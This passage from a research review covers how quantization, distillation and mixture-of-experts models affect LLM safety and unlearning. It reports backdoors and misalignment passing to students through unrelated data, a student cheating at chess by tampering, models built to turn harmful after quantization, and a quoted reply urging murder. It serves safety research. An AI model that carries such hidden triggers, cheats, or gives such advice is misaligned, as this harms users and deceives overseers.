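An edit is more likely to survive quantization if it makes larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues tried this by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. For NPO with training on kept text, this cut the 4-bit recitation score from 66.0 to 0. For NPO with a KL penalty, the recitation score fell from 70.9 to 16.1, but the question score rose from 34.2 to 36.9, so the model recited the books much less but did not forget what was in them. In one combination with gradient ascent, the model's score on a general trivia test fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues say the method is very sensitive to its settings.

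Later unlearning methods reportedly survive quantization better. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) heavily changes one type of weight matrix in the feed-forward layers. Rounding to 4 bits then brought back a little of the unlearned knowledge in Llama 2 7B and none in Gemma 7B, and it strengthened forgetting in Qwen2 7B. *Forgetting That Sticks* sets a minimum size for each weight change. Quantizing the resulting model to NF4 lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions by another four points, while general knowledge stayed within three points of the original. However, the minimum has to match the rounding grid, so a guarantee for one format doesn't extend to a coarser one.

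*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. On Llama 2 7B, the method kept recitation and question scores near zero at 4 bits and scored up to 7.9 points higher on kept material than ordinary unlearning. LoRA alone is probably not enough, since *DurableUn* found its large recoveries in a setup that combined LoRA with NF4.

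Other methods change the training objective. *QUAIL* adds a margin to the training loss, which reduced privacy leakage at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where small errors undo little of the forgetting. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports little memorisation at 4 bits on both MUSE datasets. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting also survives quantization on WMDP, though with some loss of general ability.

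Another approach redirects the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) computes the redirection from the quantized model itself, so there is no earlier edit for rounding to erase. This suits a hosted service but offers little protection for a downloadable model, because the knowledge is still in the weights and a user can run them without the redirection.

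In all these experiments the knowledge returned by accident, but Kaya points to work showing that people can also deliberately build models whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. Testing the full-precision model is therefore not enough to establish that the quantized version is safe.

### A stable refusal direction doesn't mean stable refusal

Internal signals seem to survive quantization much better than unlearning does. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared refusal directions in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after compression. After quantization with AWQ or the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.99 to 0.996, an angle of five to eight degrees. After pruning, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

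The refusal direction still affected refusals in the quantized Llama 2. Removing it made the model answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. But Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would put AWQ at 8 bits per weight, so the result may not apply to 4-bit versions.

They conclude that quantized models keep the original's safety, although their table of refusal behaviour covers only pruned models. *Q-resafe* measured behaviour in AWQ builds of the same Llama 2 chat model. Across six sampling settings, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 4.5 to 17.3 points at 4 bits and by 3.4 to 15.9 points at 8 bits. The 8-bit rise is surprisingly large compared with other audits, so rounding may not be the only cause. Still, a nearly unchanged refusal direction doesn't rule out a change in refusal.

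The direction is only a difference between two averages, which helps explain this. If rounding shifts all activations by the same amount, the direction stays the same. But the model may start answering borderline requests, because their activations now lie closer to the harmless side.

Kaya measured this position by projecting each model's activations onto the original refusal direction just before the reply, or just after the forced opening. With a forced opening, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often, and its projection fell by 0.80. Without one, its projection fell further, by 1.42, but its compliance did not change significantly. The projection also fell by 0.61 in the MXFP4 build and by 0.66 in a copy with random errors, and neither became more compliant. Across 15 altered copies, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 and not statistically significant.

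Llama-3.2-3B fitted the expected pattern slightly better, with a correlation of −0.54 across 14 copies. But the copy that refused the most, which had doubled rounding errors, had moved towards the harmless side. A build's position along the refusal direction therefore only weakly predicts whether its behaviour will change.

### Danger recognition at three precisions

*Silent Alarm* (July 2026) measures whether a model detects a dangerous prompt before it starts to reply. The method translates the activations at the end of the prompt into the words they make most available for later output, then counts how many of the top 100 words in each layer concern refusal, risk or illegality. The score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces more of these words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The 320 harmless prompts all contain alarming words, so vocabulary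 alone shouldn't produce a high score.

The study compared six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed the recognition score by no more than 0.011. The 4-bit copies used NF4:

| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
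| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Recognition fell noticeably only in Qwen3-1.7B, and at 4 bits that model gave harmful replies to about 5 fewer of the 313 prompts, which may well be chance. Harmful replies did not increase in the 4-bit copies of any of the five models that still had their refusal direction. *Silent Alarm* nevertheless concludes that growing compliance is the main weakness of quantized models, because words of willingness became relatively more common on dangerous prompts in all five copies.

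Even at full precision, models with similar recognition scores can behave very differently. The four best models differ by only 0.006 in recognition, but their rates of harmful replies range from 2.2% to 34.5%. Part of that range is probably due to grading errors. The model with extra safety training usually warns that a request is illegal and offers an alternative, which the grader may misclassify as harmful help.

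Recognition improved at 4 bits in the model whose refusal direction had been removed. *Silent Alarm* suggests that rounding partly erased that edit. This would be the same process that undoes unlearning, but acting on a harmful edit. The improvement had little practical effect, because the model still never refused a dangerous request.

These results, especially those at 8 bits, are encouraging for developers who use probes to flag dangerous requests. Developers still need to test the model's replies, because a model can represent a request as dangerous internally and still comply with it.

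### Patching a build after quantization

*Q-resafe* trains the quantized model to behave like the original. For each prompt, both models generate a reply, and training favours the original's. The method updates only the weights that matter most for safety, measured by each weight's size multiplied by its gradient, and rounds the updates to the quantized model's format.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 4 and 8 bits. With QLoRA, a method that combines quantization with fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 42.3% of the time on the 4-bit Llama. The patch reduced this to 2.4%, though the original model's rate was 0.3%. Standard preference training on every weight did equally well but took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2, so the patch mainly saves compute.

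The patch also updates 60% of the model's weights by default, which is more than its description suggests. When a test limited it to the most important 20%, 13.9% of harmful requests still succeeded. Much of the damage it repairs probably comes from fine-tuning rather than rounding, since three of the four quantization methods in the study involve further training. The main tests cover AWQ but not GGUF or MXFP4.

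### Changing the quantizer's objective

Quantizers usually try to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to stay away from the model as it was before safety training:

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_Q) − 0.75 · KL(p_base ‖ p_Q)

Here p_chat, p_base and p_Q are the next-token probabilities of the chat model, its pretrained base and the quantized copy. The first term uses the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and the second uses the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The method adjusts how the quantizer scales and rotates the weights before rounding, and it needs only 128 samples of ordinary text.

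On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 at full precision, 57.5 with the best competing quantizer and 60.1 with the new method. The new method's gains over the best competing quantizer were smaller for Llama 2 7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2 7B (0.3). The 2.6-point gain on Llama 3.1 may be partly luck, because the team chose the weight of 0.75 after trying five values on that model. The other four values averaged 58.6, only 1.1 points above the competing quantizer.

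All the tests rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. This is harsher rounding than in the usual 4-bit downloads, which round only weights, or in Kimi K3, which keeps activations at 8 bits. Wee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested weight-only formats or AWQ.

### Using quantization to restore safety

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals, and *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the later quantization step to restore them. The method trains a probe on each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests. While quantizing the fine-tuned model, it adjusts the scales and clipping limits so that activations on harmful requests move to the harmful side of the probe. For harmless requests, it preserves the layer's output.

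Deliberately pushing activations along a probe cut the rate of harmful replies from 44.2% to 8.7% in a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful. The rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5 7B, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by about two points or less. These effects on behaviour are large, even though small shifts along a refusal direction predict behaviour poorly. The probe used for such a repair can't then serve as an independent check on it.

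The main experiments use 8-bit weights and activations. They don't show whether the repair works at 4 bits, where rounding itself does more harm.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues keep the most sensitive weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. They score each weight by its squared gradient on harmful requests, minus a multiple of its squared gradient on ordinary instructions, and add a similar score for fairness. They report that this method limits the damage to safety and fairness without retraining. The safety score is based on English requests from AdvBench, but the Llama build lost most in Arabic, so tests of this repair need to include other languages.

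*Q-resafe* used a similar method for its AWQ builds of Llama 2. At 4 bits, the method kept the success rate of harmful requests within 1.3 points of the original model's in all six sampling settings.

However, protecting weights can take a lot of memory. If a share f of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest use 4, the average is 4 + 12f bits per weight, not counting the space needed to record which weights stay at 16 bits. With *Q-resafe*'s default share of 60%, the average would be 11.2 bits. Protecting just a third of the weights takes as much memory as an ordinary 8-bit build, which most audits found to behave much like the original model.

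## What students inherit from their teachers in distillation experiments

A quantized model starts from the weights its developer tested, but a distilled student usually starts as a different model and then trains on the teacher's text or probabilities. The student's behaviour can therefore come from the teacher, the model it started as, or the training itself. Experimental results differ for refusal, unwanted traits and knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

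### Harmless training data can weaken refusal

Developers mostly use distillation to pass on skills, so the training data may contain no harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested how distilling on such data affects students that already refuse harmful requests. They used three pairs of chat models: Llama 3.1 8B taught Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B taught Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B taught Qwen2.5 3B. The training data were about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss came from the reference answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities.

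The experiments also varied the prompt template. A chat template wraps each request in markers that identify the speaker. Some students were trained with these markers and others on the same text without them, but all were tested for safety in the normal chat format. The table shows the benchmark on which each student changed most.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, no chat template | Distilled, chat template | Chat template, no teacher |
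|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

*Share of harmful requests that succeeded, in percent.*

On the other benchmarks, distillation with the chat template raised the rate by 1.5 to 8.3 points.

The last column shows students trained only on the reference answers. For Gemma and Qwen, this did as much damage as distillation, so the teacher probably wasn't the cause. Further training on harmless conversations was enough to weaken their refusals. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher.

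When Budathoki and colleagues tested mismatched templates, students complied most often when teacher and student both used the chat template. The Gemma student complied with 51.4% of requests in that case, 18.3% when only the student used the chat template and 16.9% when only the teacher did. For Llama, the figures were 39.8%, 13.4% and 11.4%. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's outputs. Llama's rate of 29.8% when neither used the chat template is hard to explain simply.

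Distillation also changed the refusal direction far more than quantization did in Chhabra and Khalili's tests. Their quantized models kept a cosine similarity to the original direction of 0.99 or above. After distillation, the similarity fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama with the chat template, but stayed at 0.97 or higher without it. Llama's refusals still weakened by 17.6 points on HarmBench without the template, so here too a stable direction didn't guarantee stable behaviour.

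Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling without the chat template and deploying with it. This reduces the improvement in following instructions, and it offers little protection for a downloadable model because users can leave the template out. When tested without the template, the Gemma student distilled this way complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation, and the Qwen student complied with 57.7%, up from 44.9%.

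DeepSeek's distilled R1 models seem to show a similar loss. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found them less safe than the safety-trained models they started from.

### Students that train on a teacher's refusals

A teacher can pass on refusal more directly if the training data include harmful requests. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. The student then trains on the reasoning and answer without seeing the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

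Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, ran distillation experiments with seven teachers and six students. Most of the teachers were DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The students were Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Llama Guard filtered the teachers' answers.

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. This may be partly because the filter removes a weak teacher's harmful answers, so the students of weak and strong teachers both train on mostly safe text. If so, a teacher's own safety score is a poor guide to what its student learns. Weak teachers did make their students less capable, however. Qwen2.5 14B lost about half its score on general ability tests after training on the reasoning of the smallest R1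 model.

The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request and found that many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. They then compared each student with the model it was before training. The two models' probabilities and activations were more similar on unsafe answers than on safe ones. This suggests that the unsafe answers come from behaviour of the original model that distillation hadn't replaced.

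They used this to choose among the eight answers, picking the one whose activations were least like the original model's. This cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. However, it requires generating eight times as much text, and scores fell by 8% on tests of mathematics and 11% on tests of general knowledge.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the main experiment. For example, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had it generate only numbers. They trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on these numbers, without the instruction,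 and asked it about its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which later studies copied. The teacher receives a few three-digit numbers and continues the list. A filter discards any answer that has the wrong format or contains anything other than numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining lists, typically about 10,000, and then answers about 50 differently worded questions about its preferences.

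A student trained on a teacher's number lists named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control was needed because training on thousands of number lists could by itself change a model's answers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

Misalignment, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. The student started giving harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from its training data. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the student replied, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science quotes in the title of its article.

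### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. The core of the argument is short. Let Δ_T be the small change to the shared starting weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights. On that input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about J·Δ_T. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

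Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls through a small gradient step, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can't weaken the student's preference for owls, and will usually strengthen it slightly.

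However, the overlap can be zero. For example, if a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the teacher's training raised both weights by 0.1, then on the input (1, 0) the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's, so the student raises w₁. On the input (1, −1), the two changes cancel, so the outputs match and the student learns nothing. The choice of data therefore affects how much of a trait the student picks up, even when none of the data mention the trait.

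If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and its J is not the teacher's. The expression is then no longer a square, so the guarantee no longer holds. A student that is smaller than its teacher can't share its starting weights, because the weight matrices have different shapes, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual practice of distilling a large model into a smaller one. It is more relevant when developers train one version of a model on another's outputs, or merge several specialists into one student, as DeepSeek did for V4. Such specialists often start from the same base model as the student.

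The theorem also covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied many steps of training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only random noise, and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.

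The student still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, against 10% for guessing. The training step pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed just the component in that direction from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism causes the effect in this network. Using this removal as a defence would require a way to measure the trait, but a developer doesn't know in advance which hidden traits to look for.

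### Disputes over how robust the effect is

Several groups repeated the number experiment with open models in 2026 and got uneven results. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the experiment produced a meaningful preference in only one of four models and failed altogether to produce a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. The rank of LoRA's added matrices limits how many independent ways the model can change. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, preferences passed from teacher to student best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training could change every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time with an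 empty one.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that the first of these findings arose because Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly.

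The extra lists had to be new. Forty passes over the same 10,000 lists affected high-rank students less than two passes over 25,800 lists. Feng and colleagues think that a student with little data and many trainable weights memorises the examples, while more data or tighter limits push it towards a simpler solution, which includes the teacher's preference. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, which is a problem for developers who might have used them as a safeguard.

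Subliminal learning doesn't depend on LoRA. A single failed replication is weak evidence that a data set is safe, because the same numbers can leave one student unchanged and give another a strong preference for an animal. A favourite animal is also among the simplest traits, and a model can acquire it from one sentence of instruction.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by three of the original researchers and a new lead author, tested harder cases. It used Qwen models and gave teacher and student the same base model each time.

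| Trait | Training data | Untrained model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Number lists | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The students' training data contained no names or French, yet the students never answered in French when the name was male or missing. In the chess test, a model plays a strong chess program and can win only by tampering with the game. Control students, trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating habit, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

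The letter-counting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so the effect isn't confined to dense models. Transfer was stronger when training changed only the attention weights in both teacher and student. The student reached 59.8% in that setup, compared with 44.1% when training could change all layers.

Dubiński and colleagues present these results only as proof that such transfer is possible, and no student matched its teacher. The students in the chess test and the main backdoor test learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text. Text alone also transferred a backdoor, but this took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000 and reached 17.0% at best.

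### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same limit when they trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on text from the letter-counting Qwen teacher. Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

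The limit has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models that exist in several versions, so they could change the starting weights, the order of the training data or both. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every control student.

| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million weights) | Students above every control | Typical rise among those |
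|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences also passed about as weakly between models of different sizes and from different families. So for number data, using a different base model removes most of the effect but not all of it. The effect is intermediate when the models are closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the instruction-following and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 can each pick up some of the other's signal, though less than their own.

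Using a different base model than the teacher gave students much less protection against inheriting its traits when they learned from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also ran on-policy distillation on ordinary text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently stronger in same-model pairs.

A teacher's preference for bears probably passes to the student through the word "bear" itself, rather than through hidden signals in numbers. The teacher gives the word a little more probability everywhere, and the student learns from this even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

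### Misaligned teachers

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful behaviour passes from teacher to student under three kinds of distillation. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Each student started as a copy of its teacher from before that fine-tuning, then learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, another model removed any answer that looked misaligned.

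| Prompts | Teacher's text | Student's own text, scored by teacher | Teacher's text and full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of everyday tasks | 57.6% | 67.2% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

*Misaligned replies from Llama 3.1 8B students. The untrained model gave 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%.*

The everyday prompts included requests for advice, where a bad attitude can show in subtle ways that a filter misses. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on a similar experiment, in which people and language models could often spot traces of the teacher's preference in the filtered answers. The mathematics problems are a cleaner test, and training on them still roughly quadrupled the rate of misaligned replies.

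The middle column, on-policy distillation, matters most for current practice because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others finish their models with similar methods. When Askin and colleagues removed the students' misaligned answers before each update, the students became just as misaligned as they did without the filtering. The transfer therefore can't be explained by the teacher reinforcing answers that were misaligned by chance. Inspecting the training text can't rule out this kind of transfer.

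Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the *Nature* study, told Live Science that he thinks that at the largest AI companies, accidents of this kind are more likely than misuse. If a company merged ten specialist models into one, such an accident would require only one of them to have learned bad behaviour, for instance from a reinforcement learning task that rewarded cheating.

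### Using a safe teacher to restore safety

Askin and colleagues also tested the reverse, distilling an aligned teacher into misaligned students using ordinary prompts with no special safety content. All three methods, including the on-policy one, reduced misalignment to near the original model's level. Misaligned teachers, by contrast, never made their students fully as misaligned as themselves. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training makes alignment easier to restore. If so, a student without such training might not recover as well.

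Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, built a repair method on the same idea. They used it to repair models that an attacker had fine-tuned on a useful skill, such as writing database queries, mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. The student learns from two teachers, the model as it was before the attack for harmful requests and the attacked model, which has the skill, for database queries. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm trains on fixed examples rather than on the student's own text, so it isn't on-policy in the usual sense.

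The attacked models complied with 62% to 63% of harmful requests. After the repair, Llama 2 complied with 2.4%, Gemma 2 with 5.3% and Qwen2.5 with 7.9%. These rates were all close to those before the attack, and the models wrote database queries about as well as before. This was the favourable case, where the attack, the repair and the test all used the model's own chat template. When the repair and the test used a plain template, Llama 2 still complied with 28.3%, compared with 18.6% before the attack.

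In both studies, the teacher used to repair the model shares its starting weights. The results are therefore good evidence for someone who still has the safe original, but weaker evidence for someone who wants to make a small model safe by distilling a different large one.

### Removed knowledge

Unlearning mostly keeps knowledge out of a model's outputs without removing it from the weights, so a little fine-tuning or rounding the weights to 4 bits can bring it back. Distilling the unlearned model into a student with random starting weights can avoid this, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs never reveal the teacher's knowledge of pathogens, the student has little to learn it from. The theorem on subliminal learning assumes that teacher and student share starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect the hidden knowledge to pass to this student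 either.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that students trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned teacher behaved like it but were much harder to retrain on the removed material. Training a large model from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also tried adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and distilling the original into that copy. More noise destroys more of the knowledge still hidden in the weights, but the student then needs more computation to recover its other abilities.

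At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to retraining as one that had never seen the unwanted data, and it took 60% to 80% as much compute to produce. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also helped on WMDP.

The benefit depends on training the student from scratch. If a developer distils an unlearned teacher into an existing Qwen or Llama model, the student keeps whatever knowledge of the subject that model already had. Harmless training data won't remove it, just as it didn't replace the old unsafe behaviour in Pathmanathan and Huang's students. A student trained from scratch should also withstand 4-bit rounding better, because its weights aren't a small change away from those of a model with the knowledge, but this prediction needs to be tested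 separately.

### Judging a small model by tests of the large one

A good safety result for the teacher is weak evidence about the student, because training may have weakened the student's own refusals. Tests of the model the student started from are often more informative. DeepSeek's R1 students, for example, started as Qwen and Llama models, so they also inherit whatever safety training those models had. Two R1 students with different starting models can behave differently for that reason alone.

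A bad result for the teacher should count for more, especially if the teacher and student share a base model or the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In those cases, clean training text is not reassuring. Cloud and colleagues similarly write, in a passage quoted by Live Science, that evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data". Outsiders usually can't do this for a hosted model, because companies seldom name all the teachers they used.

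Developers can find out where a safety problem came from by testing the student, the model it started as, and a control student trained on the same prompts with answers from a teacher known to lack the trait. If both students have become less safe than the starting model, the training itself is probably the cause, as it seems to have been for Gemma and Qwen. If only the first student has, the teacher is the more likely cause. The control requires a second training run, which is affordable for a small model but may not be for one the size of V4.

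## Experiments comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models

In theory, routing could make a model less safe, because safety training may miss experts that rarely process harmful requests. It could also make a model safer, because damage from fine-tuning on harmful data about one subject might stay within the experts that handle that subject. Several small studies since September 2025 support this second possibility and describe MoE models as more resistant than dense ones, but tests of larger models in 2026 don't fit that claim.

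### Choosing a dense model for comparison

A dense model can match an MoE model's active parameters or its total parameters, but not both, so no comparison between the two can isolate the effect of routing. The models should also have had the same training, which usually means that one developer must have released both.

Alibaba's Qwen3 family allows a close but inexact comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Qwen3-30B-A3B is an MoE model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The closest dense models in the family are Qwen3-4B by active parameters and Qwen3-32B by total parameters. In September 2025, researchers gave all three models the same harmful requests from three test sets: HEx-PHI (300 requests), HarmBench (200) and AgentHarm (52). They ran each test with and without the written reasoning that Qwen3 models can produce before answering.

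| Model | Written reasoning | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | On | 22.9% | 22.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | On | 23.1% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | On | 14.1% | 15.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | Off | 15.4% | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | Off | 7.6% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | Off | 7.4% | 10.5% | 17.3% |

*Share of replies that a GPT-4.1 judge rated harmful.*

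The MoE model did better than Qwen3-4B in all six comparisons, and better than Qwen3-32B when both models reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, it was level with Qwen3-32B on HEx-PHI and worse on the other two sets. On HarmBench it complied with about 21 requests, compared with 9 for Qwen3-32B. Routing can therefore appear helpful or harmful within the same model family, depending on the dense model and the reasoning setting.

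Dense models also differ from one another. With reasoning on, the dense Qwen3-8B gave harmful replies to 15.7% of the HEx-PHI requests, a rate much closer to the MoE model's than to either dense model's in the table.

Fine-tuning experiments should also match how much each model learns. The average expert in gpt-oss-120b processes only one token in 32, so 5,400 training examples give it about as much data as 170 would give a dense layer. An MoE model may therefore seem resistant to harmful training because it has learned less from the data. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well each model learned the fine-tuning task.

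### Four pairs trained on mathematics

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as the distillation experiments showed. The paper with the Qwen3 comparison also tested whether this happens less in MoE models, by fine-tuning four dense–MoE pairs on GSM8K, a set of more than 7,400 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. It matched the models in each pair as closely as possible on training, release date and active parameters, so each MoE model stores roughly seven to ten times as many weights as its dense partner.

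The control kept the stories from the GSM8K problems but replaced each question with one that a model could answer by copying a few words. For example, a question about how many clips Natalia sold became a question about what she sold.

| Dense / MoE pair | Mathematics, dense | Mathematics, MoE | Copying, dense | Copying, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.29 | −0.42 | −4.77 | −4.39 |
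| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.70 | −0.05 | −2.18 | −3.66 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini / Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.75 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −5.32 |
| Mistral 7B / Mixtral 8x7B | +11.28 | +16.64 | +7.16 | +13.31 |
| Average | +6.51 | +4.04 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

*Change in the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning, in percentage points.*

The averages after mathematics training favour the MoE models, but the Mistral and Mixtral pair strongly affects them. Without that pair, the dense average rises by 4.9 points and the MoE average falls by 0.2. Mixtral accounts for the whole rise in the MoE average, and it deteriorated more than Mistral, its dense counterpart.

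Mixtral is also the least sparse of the four MoE models, which fits the idea that sparsity protects a model. But Mistral 7B and Mixtral are the oldest pair, and they were the only models to become less safe after the copying exercise. Weak safety training before the experiment would explain their results equally well.

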